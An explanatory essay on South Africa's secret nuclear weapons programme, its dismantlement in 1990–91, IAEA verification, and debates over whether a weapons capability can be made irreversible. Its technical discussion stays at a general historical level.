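# South Africa's nuclear dismantlement and whether a weapons capability can be erased

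## How South Africa made nuclear weapons and gave them up

Between 1979 and 1989, South Africa's apartheid government secretly built six nuclear explosive devices. In 1990 and 1991 it dismantled them and joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and in 1993 it publicly disclosed what it had done. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union and sent them back to Russia. The historians van Wyk and Möser point out in *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (2019) that South Africa is the only state that has destroyed an arsenal it built itself. It is therefore the only case that offers evidence on whether a country can lose the ability to make nuclear weapons once it has learned how.

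### Enrichment, gun-type bombs and safeguards

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of the isotope uranium-238. Uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 per cent of it, and enrichment means raising that share. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant must use their very small difference in mass to separate them. Each stage raises the uranium-235 share only slightly, so an enrichment plant links many stages into a cascade. South Africa's nuclear power station at Koeberg, near Cape Town, needs uranium enriched to about 3 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons normally use 90 per cent or more.

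The hardest part of building a nuclear explosive is getting enough HEU or plutonium, according to the 1994 history of the programme by ISIS, a research institute in Washington. The rest can be fairly simple if the builder accepts a crude design. In a gun-type device, a propellant drives one piece of HEU down a barrel into another, and the two are large enough to sustain a chain reaction only when combined. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way, and the United States dropped it without having tested one. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley 2020) gives this as one reason for South Africa's choice, because engineers can check a gun-type design without a nuclear explosion, which suited a government that wanted deniability. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who inspected the programme's remains in 1993. A gun-type device needs much more HEU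 than an implosion weapon, which uses explosives to compress the nuclear material. ISIS reports a preliminary estimate that the HEU for South Africa's seven planned devices would have been enough for fourteen implosion weapons.

A country that joins the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must sign a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state gives the IAEA an inventory of all its nuclear material, and of the facilities that hold it, as of the day the agreement takes effect. Inspectors check the inventory and then keep checking that the material stays in peaceful use. They measure material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the amount from which they cannot rule out the making of one explosive device. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), it is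 25 kg of contained uranium-235.

These duties apply from the date a country joins. The treaty does not require a new member to disclose earlier weapons work, and it does not bind countries that have not joined. South Africa did not join until 1991. Its research reactor SAFARI-1, which the United States had supplied, operated under IAEA safeguards from 1965, but those covered only that reactor and its fuel. Inspectors had no right to enter the plant that made the HEU for the weapons.

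### From mining explosives to a deterrent

South Africa produces uranium largely as a by-product of other mining, and in the 1950s it became one of the world's main suppliers by selling to the United States and Britain for their nuclear weapons. The United States also helped build up South Africa's nuclear science by training its scientists and supplying the SAFARI-1 research reactor (Pabian, 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*). The state's Atomic Energy Board, which became the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) in 1982, had its research centre at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Enrichment research started in secret in a small warehouse in central Pretoria, and by the end of 1967 the process had worked on a laboratory scale. In July 1970 the prime minister, John Vorster, announced the enrichment project to Parliament as a peaceful one. Construction of the Y-Plant, a pilot enrichment plant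 beside Pelindaba, began the next year.

The explosives work began as an idea for the mining industry, at a time when the United States was developing nuclear explosives for civil engineering under its Plowshare programme. A committee of the Board took up the question in 1969, and in March 1971 the minister of mines authorised secret research. J. W. de Villiers, who probably led the work and later chaired the AEC, recalled that three engineers did all the ballistics research and the theoretical study of implosion. From 1972 a small team borrowed space at Somchem, a propulsion laboratory in the Cape. An Armscor official later told ISIS that Somchem's managers may not have known what the team was doing. In May 1974 the team fired a scale model containing no nuclear material. The Board reported that a nuclear explosive was feasible, and Vorster approved its development and an underground test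 site.

The sources disagree mainly about exactly what Vorster approved. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which inspectors compiled from programme records and interviews, states that he redirected the work towards a limited nuclear deterrent in 1974. F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, also dated the decision to 1974. Stumpf (1995), who headed the AEC and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, maintained that the 1974 approval covered only peaceful explosives and that the official purpose changed in about 1977. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, an annotated chronology by Barletta and Ellington (1999), adds two more dates, October 1978 from officials of the state arms company Armscor and 1973 from a partly declassified American intelligence report.

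Some of this disagreement is about definitions. One Armscor official called the Board's entire programme civilian because the Board never made anything that could fly. Stumpf describes the project as peaceful, although it was top secret and had its own test shafts. He attributes the secrecy to the sensitivity of the enrichment plant and the world's hostile reaction to India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion in 1974. Kelley thinks senior Board officials probably had military ambitions even at this stage. The hardware can't show which purpose was intended, since the same gun-type device would have served either, and officials destroyed most of the classified papers before outsiders could read them. The safest reading is probably that a weapon was a real option by 1974 and formal policy by April 1978, when Vorster's government adopted a written deterrent strategy.

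By mid-1977 the Board had two usable shafts at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, and a complete gun-type device, but no HEU to put in it. The Y-Plant had reached full operation only in March. The Board planned a "cold test" for August, a fully instrumented rehearsal with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot explode, and a real test for 1978. On 30 July a Soviet satellite spotted the site. Moscow alerted Washington, American intelligence confirmed the find, and France, which had the contract to build Koeberg, warned of "grave consequences". South Africa abandoned the site in August.

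Western governments believed they had headed off a nuclear explosion. South Africa said the planned test was a cold test, which ISIS finds plausible. The Y-Plant's record supports this account, because the plant did not produce its first small quantity of HEU until January 1978. In August 1977, the only known HEU in the country was American reactor fuel under safeguards.

South Africa's isolation deepened in the same years. Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975, and South Africa was soon fighting there. The United States stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1 in 1975, 1976 or 1977, depending on the source. In 1977 South Africa lost its seat on the IAEA's board to Egypt, and the UN imposed a mandatory arms embargo. A 1978 American law blocked delivery of uranium that the United States had already enriched for Koeberg. Stumpf, an interested witness, argues that the fuel cut-offs pushed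 South Africa into full proliferation and deprived Washington of the little leverage it had. But South Africa's Atomic Energy Board had been working on a nuclear explosive since 1971, so the cut-offs can at most explain why the programme grew and turned military.

In 1978 the Board built a second, smaller device, and in November 1979 it loaded the device with the Y-Plant's first batch of HEU, enriched to about 80 per cent. This was the first South African nuclear explosive that its builders expected to work. It was meant for a quick underground demonstration and was never converted into a weapon that an aircraft could carry. For a time it was kept in an abandoned coal mine at Witbank.

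On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic of the kind a nuclear explosion produces. A panel appointed by President Carter concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Naval Research Laboratory and Los Alamos disagreed. Stumpf denies that South Africa was involved, arguing that no device contained HEU until November 1979 and that no South African station measured fallout. The first argument is good if the November date is right, and the IAEA gives the same date. But it does not rule out the other rumour, that Israel carried out a test by itself.

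### Armscor and the six devices

In 1979 the government gave the job of building weapons to Armscor and left the Board with HEU production and theoretical work. Kelley traces the change to the embarrassment in the Kalahari, which he blames on scientists with no training in military security. Armscor built a new plant, Circle, deep inside a vehicle-testing ground about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba, and opened it in May 1981. The sign at the turn-off read "Workshop". Armscor's engineers thought nobody could be confident that the 1979 device would go off when intended, or that it wouldn't go off by accident.

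Armscor was slow to build its own devices. It finished a first prototype in 1982, in April by its own account and in December according to Stumpf and the IAEA. No version passed the full set of safety and reliability requirements until August 1987. Stumpf says devices were built at an orderly pace of somewhat under one a year, in step with the supply of HEU. The IAEA attributes the long gap mainly to a rigorous qualification programme. Kelley says that a dummy test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, that the engineers spent years correcting it, and that other histories have covered up or ignored the gap. The IAEA lists one device completed in 1979, one in 1982 and four between 1987 and 1989, which fits Kelley's account much better than Stumpf's. For most of the 1980s, then, the arsenal consisted of a demonstration device and a flawed prototype.

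In September 1985 the government of P. W. Botha capped the programme at seven gun-type devices and stopped all work towards plutonium weapons. When de Klerk disclosed the programme to Parliament in March 1993, he said seven was the minimum needed for testing and for keeping a credible deterrent afterwards. South African officials gave more detail at a workshop in Zimbabwe in early April. PPNN's *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), the record of that workshop, explains that seven devices would ensure a successful test explosion even if some of them failed.

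The cap limited the number of devices but barely restricted research on better ones. Work on implosion continued, and Armscor built a second complex near Circle, the Advena Central Laboratories, for advanced gun-type and implosion weapons. It also planned to replace all seven devices with improved ones by 2000. Stumpf calls the advanced work very limited and mainly theoretical. That is hard to reconcile with a new laboratory complex, although Armscor told ISIS that it never carried out an implosion test or built a prototype. When production stopped in November 1989, South Africa had six complete devices, plus the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh. Kelley counts only five of the six as weapons, because the 1979 device could be used only in a test shaft.

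The programme was cheap. Stumpf puts the total below 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, and the PPNN record gives 700 to 800 million, less than half a per cent of the defence budget. ISIS reports that the annual running costs of the Armscor programme rose from about 10 million rand in the early 1980s to 20 or 25 million at the end. If these figures are roughly right, most of the money went on something other than building the devices, presumably enrichment. The workforce was also small. Circle had about 100 people in the early 1980s, 20 of whom built devices, and 300 by 1989. The PPNN figures, which seem to cover the whole programme, are 400 people at any one time and about 1,000 over its lifetime.

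### The three-phase strategy

The strategy of April 1978 had three phases. In the first, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an outside force threatened its territory (planners had in mind Soviet-backed Cuban troops), South Africa would move to the second phase and confidentially tell the United States, and perhaps other powers, that it had them. If those powers did not step in, it would move to the third phase and either announce its weapons publicly or carry out an underground test.

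Pabian calls this strategy a "catalytic" deterrent because the weapons were meant mainly to frighten Washington into intervening, not to deter the enemy in the field. Armscor argued that Western governments would take the threat seriously only if the devices were deliverable, although a test device would seem to be enough for that purpose. South Africa never went beyond the first phase of the strategy.

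It did prepare for the third when Armscor built a shed over one of the Kalahari shafts, pumped out the water and confirmed that the shaft was still usable. Stumpf dates this work to 1987. Relying on that date, the South African scholar Renfrew Christie argued that the threat of a test had helped drive the Cubans out of Angola. Pabian's later evidence puts the work in September and October 1988, after the ceasefire that August. If that is right, Christie's argument fails, and the work looks more like a precaution in case the peace broke down.

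It is unclear whether the strategy would have worked. Van Wyk and Möser found a foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988 which argued that merely confirming the arsenal might provoke the superpowers into pre-emptive action. It is also unclear whether the three phases were the whole plan. Everyone who says that South Africa never meant to use the weapons took part in the programme or in the government that ran it. Roger Jardine, then science policy coordinator of the African National Congress (ANC), did not believe the claim, and ISIS reports that many ANC members thought the government would have dropped the bombs on black Africans to preserve white rule. Kelley, however, found little sign in the programme's documents that the armed forces had ever set military requirements, which somewhat supports the official account.

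### Ending the programme

In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement providing for Cuba's withdrawal from Angola and Namibia's independence. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and at once asked a committee of experts to review the weapons programme. In November the government decided to end it, for both foreign and domestic reasons. The Y-Plant shut down on 1 February 1990, and on 26 February de Klerk signed the order to dismantle the devices, melt down their HEU and return it to the AEC. Dismantling began that July and was kept as secret as the construction had been.

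South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, though it could have signed earlier. Van Wyk and Möser give two reasons for the delay. De Klerk feared that the white right wing would call it a sell-out, and the government wanted to use its disarmament as a bargaining chip for readmission to international nuclear affairs. *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, MacKinnon's (2025) review of Möser's book on the subject, gives the further reason that Pretoria wanted the neighbouring African states to join first. The United States and the Soviet Union together pressed those states to do so.

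The safeguards agreement followed on 16 September, almost ten weeks after accession (Stumpf says seven). HEU from the devices was still being moved from Circle to the AEC when South Africa joined the treaty, and the last of it arrived during the night of 5 September. By the time the agreement took effect, Armscor had no HEU left and had decontaminated the plant. In the inventory it submitted on 30 October, South Africa therefore listed a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal at Pelindaba but no weapons programme. The treaty did not require it to say where the metal came from.

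The inspectors who arrived in November guessed the secret, but confidentiality rules kept them quiet. The government stayed silent because it feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq, and because it was negotiating the end of apartheid. Leaks reached the press anyway, and by late 1992 the ANC was charging that the government might have hidden some of the material.

On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built six of seven planned nuclear devices and had destroyed all six. He opened the former weapons sites and their records to the IAEA. In September the agency reported that its findings were consistent with his account. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after the speech, interpreted it as an attempt to end scrutiny at home and abroad. The speech was candid but incomplete. De Klerk said that South Africa had never acquired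 nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country, but ISIS lists foreign machine tools and furnaces among the programme's equipment. It also lists a stock of tritium, which can boost a bomb's yield, and says that some of it came from Israel.

De Klerk also argued that the money had not been wasted. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), he said that the enrichment technology and the nuclear material remained "an important asset for South Africa" and that the country intended to keep both.

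## What counts as a weapons capability, and what would count as erasing it

A country can destroy its nuclear weapons but keep its uranium and enrichment technology. Whether it can still make new weapons depends on what the ability to make them consists of.

Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, divide a weapons capability into fissile material (HEU or plutonium), delivery vehicles, and the infrastructure and people of the weapons complex. The last of these mixes things that a government would have to get rid of in very different ways. Splitting it up gives a longer list. In 1989, before the South African government decided to stop, the parts were roughly these:

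- fissile material: the HEU in six devices and in the core of a seventh
- the means of making more: the Y-Plant
- designs and records: the drawings, calculations and computer programs of Armscor and the AEC
- tools and facilities: the workshops at Circle, the new Advena laboratories, the two shafts at Vastrap
- skilled people: about 400 at any one time
- organisation: the budget, secrecy rules and division of labour that joined Armscor to the AEC
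- delivery systems: aircraft that could carry the devices
- intent: a government that wanted the weapons

Some of these parts can replace others. A state with an enrichment plant can replace lost HEU, and experienced engineers can redo lost drawings and order new tools, but drawings alone can't replace the engineers' experience. A government is unlikely to give up all its delivery systems, because almost all of them can also carry conventional weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intent to do so. A change of government can alter intent much faster than a state can build an enrichment plant.

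In 1993, the IAEA team set out to check South Africa's nuclear material, weapon components, laboratories, equipment and test shafts, and the destruction of design information. None of its listed objectives concerned the people in the weapons programme. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, delivery systems were off limits by prior agreement because questions about them could have exposed South Africa's conventional forces. The team also planned to consult South Africa on how to maintain assurance that the capability "would not be regenerated", so it evidently didn't think that checking objects would be enough.

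### Disarmed, denuclearized or only unarmed

Writers use several overlapping terms, and the main ones have no agreed legal definition. Kelley takes nuclear disarmament to mean the reduction, limitation or abolition of nuclear weapons or forces, so a treaty that cut an arsenal by a tenth would count. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London verification institute VERTIC, uses the term only for a country that has no nuclear weapons left, and South Africa meets both definitions.

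Dismantlement is the physical work of taking apart weapons and the apparatus used to make them, and it can go on for years without disarmament in the VERTIC sense. Russia agreed in 1993 to turn 500 tonnes of weapons-grade HEU into fuel for American power stations. It dismantled many warheads to do this but kept a large arsenal.

Kelley uses "denuclearization" to mean eliminating the military infrastructure and materials needed to make weapons, including dealing with the HEU and plutonium. His example is Project Sapphire, in which the United States secretly removed about 600 kg of HEU from Kazakhstan in 1994. He classes it as denuclearization without disarmament because it involved no weapons. South Africa gave up every weapon but kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium metal under inspection. Kelley still counts it as denuclearized because other governments trusted it, so the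 label depends partly on whether other governments trust the country. They did not trust Libya, which gave up a failing weapons programme in 2003, and the United States took away even a storage cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that most enrichment plants process.

Rollback means giving up a capability already acquired, as South Africa did. Most NPT members never had one to give up. Latency means having no weapons but being able to make them within some period. South Africa was latent from mid-1977, when it had a device but no HEU, until it loaded a device with HEU a little over two years later. A rollback can easily end in latency if the government destroys the weapons but keeps most of the means of making them.

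Irreversibility is how much time and money a country would need to return to weapons, and how much risk of detection it would face. According to a United Nations conference paper, the word does not appear in the NPT. The treaty's members first adopted it as a principle in 2000. North Korea's "disablement" of its Yongbyon site scores low because the measures were meant to delay a restart by only about a year. France scores higher because it dismantled its Pacific test centre and the plants that had made its weapons material. Since every country without weapons falls somewhere on this scale, Cliff and colleagues suggest that "unarmed" may describe such countries better than "disarmed".

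### When is a broken thing broken enough?

South Africa had only partly destroyed some components, so the IAEA team needed a rule for when to count one as destroyed. A component qualified if any one of these was no longer possible: measuring or reproducing its critical dimensions, recognising its function, or reconstituting it "faster or more economically than it could be redesigned or rebuilt". The first two conditions stop a thief or a foreign government from learning from the scrap, but they do little to hinder South Africa's own engineers, who already knew the dimensions. Only the third bears on whether South Africa itself could use the remains.

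The agency and the South African authorities agreed on a similar comparison for the test shafts in the Kalahari. A shaft was useless once restoring it would be more difficult or more expensive than building a new one. This wording is slightly looser than the rule for components, because either condition is enough. A component passes only if restoring it would be neither faster nor cheaper than replacing it.

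If we leave time and difficulty aside, both rules depend only on R, the cost of restoring the old object, and N, the cost of making a new one. The object counts as destroyed when R is at least as large as N.

Suppose a new shaft costs 10 million. Pumping out an intact but flooded shaft might cost 1 million, so it fails the test. If the shaft is filled with sand, clearing it might cost 6 million, and it still fails. Adding concrete plugs raises the cost to 12 million, and the shaft passes. A government that wants a shaft will now dig a new one for 10 million. Adding more concrete until restoration costs 100 million would change nothing, because the government would pay the smaller of R and N. Destruction can therefore raise the cost of rearming no higher than N.

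So everything depends on how large N is, and N depends on who is doing the building. The figures in this table are invented, in millions:

| Object | Restore the old one | Build new with the former staff | Build new as a beginner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test shaft | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Metal workshop | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Set of machined parts | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Drawings and calculations | 5 | 4 | 33 |
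| Total | 29 | 24 | 80 |

Every object passes, since in each row restoring costs more than building new with the former staff. Yet the state can replace the lot for 24 million, less than a third of what a beginner would pay. If the staff retire or forget their trade, their costs will drift towards the beginner's, although nobody has touched a single object. (How fast skills decay is a matter for evidence, and the evidence is contested.)

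The test is even easier to pass for a state with competent staff, so it requires the least destruction from the states best able to rebuild. The wrecked parts in the table would cost 3 million to repair, and they count as destroyed only because the former staff could make new ones for 2 million. A beginner would have to spend 12 million on new parts, so the same wreckage would be worth repairing and would not count as destroyed.

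HEU does not appear in the table, and it would have failed the destruction test badly. A melted-down core can be restored by casting and machining the metal again, while starting over would require enriching natural uranium, which was probably the most expensive part of the South African programme. No one proposed applying the test to the HEU. The agency put it under safeguards instead, relying on noticing if anyone took the material rather than on making it hard to use.

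The rule still suits its purpose. The team wanted to be sure that no leftover object gave South Africa a head start, and a comparison with new construction is a sensible way to check that. Other nuclear rules work in the same way. The IAEA can stop safeguarding nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable", and as early as the 1960s its member states argued that this should be an economic judgement as well as a technical one. Mayhew and colleagues recount that a group of consultants tried in 1989 to define "uneconomic to recover" for waste, and failed. In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed only that surplus weapons plutonium should become roughly as hard to use in weapons as the next best source, the much larger stock of plutonium in spent reactor fuel.

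### The argument from knowledge

People who doubt that disarmament can last often appeal to the fact that nobody can forget how to make a bomb. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A state that knows how to build nuclear weapons can build them, given enough money, time and political will.
2. A state that disarms cannot destroy this knowledge.
3. So a disarmed state can always rearm if it is determined enough.
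4. Disarmament that a state can undo is reversible.
5. So nuclear disarmament is always reversible.

Most specialists accept the conclusion in this technical sense, though they disagree about how much it matters. Mayhew and colleagues list the conclusion among the few points on which the field largely agrees.

Premise 1 includes the condition "given enough money, time and political will", which makes it true of almost any industrial country, including those that have never built a weapon, because the basic physics is public. The argument is therefore no reason to think that a former nuclear power is closer to a bomb than a neighbour of similar wealth. If it is closer, that must be because of its material, its plants or its people, which a government can at least partly give up.

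Premise 2 is well supported for textbook knowledge but less so for workshop skill. Cliff and colleagues argue that machinists learn some of their craft only on the job, so if a generation died without training successors, the next would have to reinvent it. Mayhew and colleagues reply that the essential ideas are decades old and that a determined state could recreate the rest, though more slowly and perhaps with a more primitive weapon. The possibility of a more primitive weapon is little reassurance in South Africa's case, because its devices were about as primitive as nuclear weapons get.

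The main reply concerns premise 4. "Reversible" in that sense covers both a return to weapons that takes a week and one that takes ten years. Other countries would have good reason to care which it was, because ten years leaves time to notice and respond. Cliff and colleagues therefore treat irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty, rather than as all or nothing, which is the dictionary meaning. A 2018 paper from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments and experts, added the time needed and the likelihood of detection, and used the phrase "adequate" irreversibility.

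It is a good reply, but somebody has to decide what is adequate, and nobody has produced an agreed figure. A burden that deters one government may not deter another that believes its survival is at stake. The chance of detection is also an unreliable safeguard if inspections stop. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provided for inspections for only ten years after the last missile was gone. Each side later suspected the other of cheating, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. For a related reason, Cliff and colleagues insist that verification and irreversibility are separate. Inspectors may catch a state rearming, and the fear of being caught may deter it, but inspectors can't stop it.

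### Ritchie's account of "unmaking"

On the scale of cost and difficulty, a capability is a stock of assets that a government can run down. Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, sees it more as an activity that people have to keep up. He draws on sociological studies of large technical systems such as electricity networks. In his view, a weapons complex exists only as long as people fund programmes, train recruits, write manuals, refurbish weapons and keep politicians' support, and it starts to break down when they stop.

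He describes the complex as four kinds of element and the links between them. Materials are the objects and infrastructure. Competencies are know-how, including tacit knowledge that people acquire only by practice. Meanings are the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary or legitimate. Institutions are the organisations and their settled ways of working. When the links break, an element may disappear, lie dormant or become part of another system, as South African machine tools did when they went to commercial industry.

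The further the process has gone, the harder it is to reverse. Ritchie borrows a distinction from Zahar Koretsky, who studies declining technologies. In "weak decline", people no longer make or use the technology, but the other elements are still in place and they could restart it fairly easily. In "strong decline", materials are gone, skilled people have left and the remaining pieces no longer fit together, so a state would have to reinvent its weapons programme rather than resume it. Ritchie thinks nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in this sense, even though the textbooks would still exist.

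By this standard, the 1993 tests covered one of the four kinds of element, the materials, and some of the written knowledge. Ritchie gives much more weight to meanings than the inspectors could have. He regards stigma as the strongest form of irreversibility in the realm of ideas and compares it with slavery, which Britain could physically bring back, though it is hard to imagine the social changes that would make it acceptable. He also argues that dismantling a complex requires new institutions. His main example is the American programmes that found civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists and paid for the destruction of missiles.

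His best evidence comes from nuclear testing. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, and a 1993 presidential directive required it to remain able to resume them within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. Even so, a 2021 study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline. It cited a former Los Alamos official who said the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". If a rich state struggles to preserve an option it wants to keep, a state that has renounced the option should lose it faster.

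The American evidence is a limited guide to South Africa because it concerns a very sophisticated arsenal. The time needed also depends on the kind of test. In 2017 the US Department of Energy allowed five years for a test to develop a new capability and two to three years for a fully instrumented test of the existing stockpile, but only six to ten months for a simple test. The wider American weapons complex also never reached strong decline, because the government became alarmed in the 1990s and spent heavily to repair it. Ritchie concedes that a simple fission bomb for delivery by aircraft would be much easier to recreate than a modern missile warhead, and that a civilian nuclear industry could preserve relevant skills and materials, and both points apply closely to South Africa.

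### How much irreversibility to aim for

Some writers doubt that governments should make disarmament as hard to reverse as possible. In the 1980s the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which states would abolish their arsenals but stay able to rebuild them. No state would gain much by cheating, since the others could soon follow. Cliff and colleagues contrast this with the National Academy of Sciences' objections that permitted weapons work would give cheats practice and cover, and that in a crisis every state able to rearm would have a reason to do so first. The analysts George Perkovich and James Acton added that weapons laboratories already struggled to recruit and keep skilled staff. Ritchie's account of test readiness supports this.

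A milder version of Schell's point is about getting states to disarm at all. Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams call it the "irreversibility paradox": governments are more willing to sign agreements they can leave, so a withdrawal clause makes disarmament both more likely and less permanent. New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* is more scornful, and says irreversibility has acquired an almost "totemic importance" among disarmers. Participants at a meeting described in British Pugwash's *Pugwash Meeting on Irreversibility in the Nuclear Domain* settled for resilience as more realistic than absolute irreversibility.

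Those who want disarmament to be harder to reverse disagree about how far it should go. Cliff and colleagues put the dismantling of warheads at the bottom of their scale and the abandonment of all nuclear infrastructure at the top. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons falls in between, since it requires states to eliminate their weapons facilities or convert them irreversibly, but protects civilian nuclear energy. Ritchie extends the scale to limits on conventional forces and even a decline of militarism, but acknowledges that such demands might discourage states from disarming. Mayhew and colleagues survey a continuing dispute over whether governments need an agreed definition of irreversibility before they can make progress. They guess that a working definition will come out of negotiations, which seems right, given that the inspectors in South Africa wrote two usable tests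 without one.

Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, finds that South African policymakers understand irreversibility as taking fissile material out of military use and putting it under international safeguards. On her account, South Africa would go further and give up its HEU and its right to enrich uranium only as part of a broader move in which the nuclear-armed states also disarmed.

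## Destruction: what happened to the devices, documents and equipment

South African officials took far more care over the uranium in their bombs than over anything else the programme had made. They could trace the HEU from the devices back to the AEC almost gram by gram. They kept poor records or none for many of the other bomb parts, and they shredded most of the programme's papers in less than a week.

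De Klerk assigned the dismantlement to a steering committee of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the armed forces, chaired by Stumpf. According to the instructions reproduced on the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the committee was to dismantle the devices, return all the HEU to the AEC, and destroy all the devices' hardware, along with the technical information on their design and manufacture. It was also to decontaminate Armscor's plant and convert it to commercial work or conventional weapons, close the Y-Plant as soon as possible, and advise the government on when to join the NPT.

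### The uranium and the rooms that held it

The committee drew up safety and security procedures before dismantling began in July 1990. According to ISIS, Circle kept each device in two sections, and both could leave the vault together only after three ministers and the head of government had each entered part of a code. Workers melted the HEU and cast it into ingots, which they stored in a vault on shelves that prevented an accidental chain reaction. Deliveries to the AEC ran from 14 March to 6 September 1991, always at night. Armscor at first had soldiers patrol the road, but withdrew them when they attracted the attention of local people.

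During production, Armscor staff weighed the HEU to the nearest tenth of a gram whenever it left or returned to the vault. The dismantling records for the HEU parts were detailed enough for the IAEA to match them with the AEC's accounts, and it concluded in 1993 that Armscor had returned all the HEU supplied to it. The IAEA could not do the same for the natural and depleted uranium in the experimental devices, because neither Armscor nor the AEC had recorded any transfers of it. Officials explained that they had regarded it as ordinary metal. This gap matters much less than a gap in the HEU records would have, because natural and depleted uranium can't sustain a nuclear explosion.

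Workers removed almost all of Circle's uranium workshop, in what was among the most thorough destruction of the whole operation. They took out walls, broke up the concrete floor and brought radioactivity down to background level. An Armscor official told ISIS that they wanted the rooms clean enough to plausibly deny that the programme had ever existed. The equipment for melting and casting HEU was contaminated, so it went to the AEC. The AEC then had both the weapon-grade metal and the means of casting it, though from November 1991 inspectors visited about once a month.

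The AEC began taking apart the high-enrichment end of the Y-Plant as soon as the plant closed. Stumpf reported that by 1995 the AEC had cleared that building and was constructing a prototype laser enrichment unit there. The unit was under IAEA safeguards and was meant to produce only low-enriched uranium.

### The other parts of the bombs

Armscor's staff sorted the mechanical, electrical and pyrotechnic parts by how much each would reveal about the design. They broke some sensitive parts down into raw material or harmless pieces, cut up and melted others, and detonated the pyrotechnic ones. Their records of this work were brief handwritten lists of the systems they had removed from the deliverable devices. They told the IAEA that they had kept no dismantling records for the 1979 demonstration device or the experimental models.

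In April 1993 South Africa showed the inspectors a number of destroyed and half-destroyed parts. Circle had also kept its build logs, in which engineers had recorded the history of each finished weapon and experimental device. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, describes how they checked the numbers on the parts against the logs in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors published by PNNL, an American government laboratory. He spent about four days in a vault making the comparison. The logs were in Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Belgium and knew enough Dutch to read them. The IAEA reported that the numbers agreed.

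This was good evidence that the surviving parts came from the declared weapons. It was weaker evidence about the missing parts, because their absence from the vault didn't show whether they had been melted down or taken home.

Kelley calls the destruction haphazard. Many parts went into storage. Workers had cut up the gun barrels to make them unusable but kept the pieces, which he thought could have served as models for a new programme. Gauges and odd components were still lying around the workshops months after the programme officially ended. Even so, he judged that the weapons were certainly beyond re-use. The IAEA's team asked South Africa to finish destroying any part, photograph or drawing that could reveal sensitive dimensions, and ISIS reports that the destruction of minor components continued into 1994.

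### Machine tools, software and rocket motors

Many of the inspectors had come from Iraq, where the IAEA had destroyed buildings and supervised the destruction of machinery worth millions of dollars. South Africa was anxious to avoid the same treatment, and largely did. Armscor decontaminated the machine tools that had shaped HEU and explosives and made them available for commercial work. Kelley traces much of the equipment to Pretoria Metal Pressings, next door to Advena, and to Denel Aviation, an aircraft company that also belonged to the state arms industry.

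Machine tools that had cut bomb parts could cut them again, so this arrangement depended on monitoring. Perricos says that inspectors visited the new owners to verify that the equipment from Circle was still being used only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA inspected it again in 2004 and found that the programme's parts had gone to other industries.

The history of some equipment is less clear. Cirincione, Wolfsthal and Rajkumar (2004) relay unconfirmed reports that the AEC secretly sold China equipment from its dismantled nuclear facilities. Kelley says South Africa also had a promising programme to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which the 1993 team did not examine because it fell outside the agreed scope of the investigation. He says all of the programme's hardware and documentation later disappeared. If he is right, the inspectors kept track of the lathes but not of the centrifuge technology,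 which was more useful.

Armscor also had computerised equipment for testing weapon systems. The South African authorities said that they had made it useless by destroying the software. The IAEA reported this as the authorities' statement, and probably could not have done more. Destroyed software is harder to verify than a severed gun barrel, because an erased disk doesn't show whether someone copied it first.

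The IAEA could not inspect delivery systems, but American missile inspectors severely cut back South Africa's missile work in about 1994. At the Somchem factory, the pits used to cast large rocket motors were partly filled with concrete, leaving room only for small ones.

### The Kalahari shafts

The IAEA had identified the Vastrap test site on its own. Its September 1992 report mentions a visit there, when the air force was using the site as a target range. Kelley recalls that the South Africans at first presented the shed over the deeper shaft as a garage and had placed a stand for draining engine oil over the hole. He is probably describing the visit mentioned in the report, although he dates it to 1993, because a cover story would have had little point after de Klerk's speech in March of that year.

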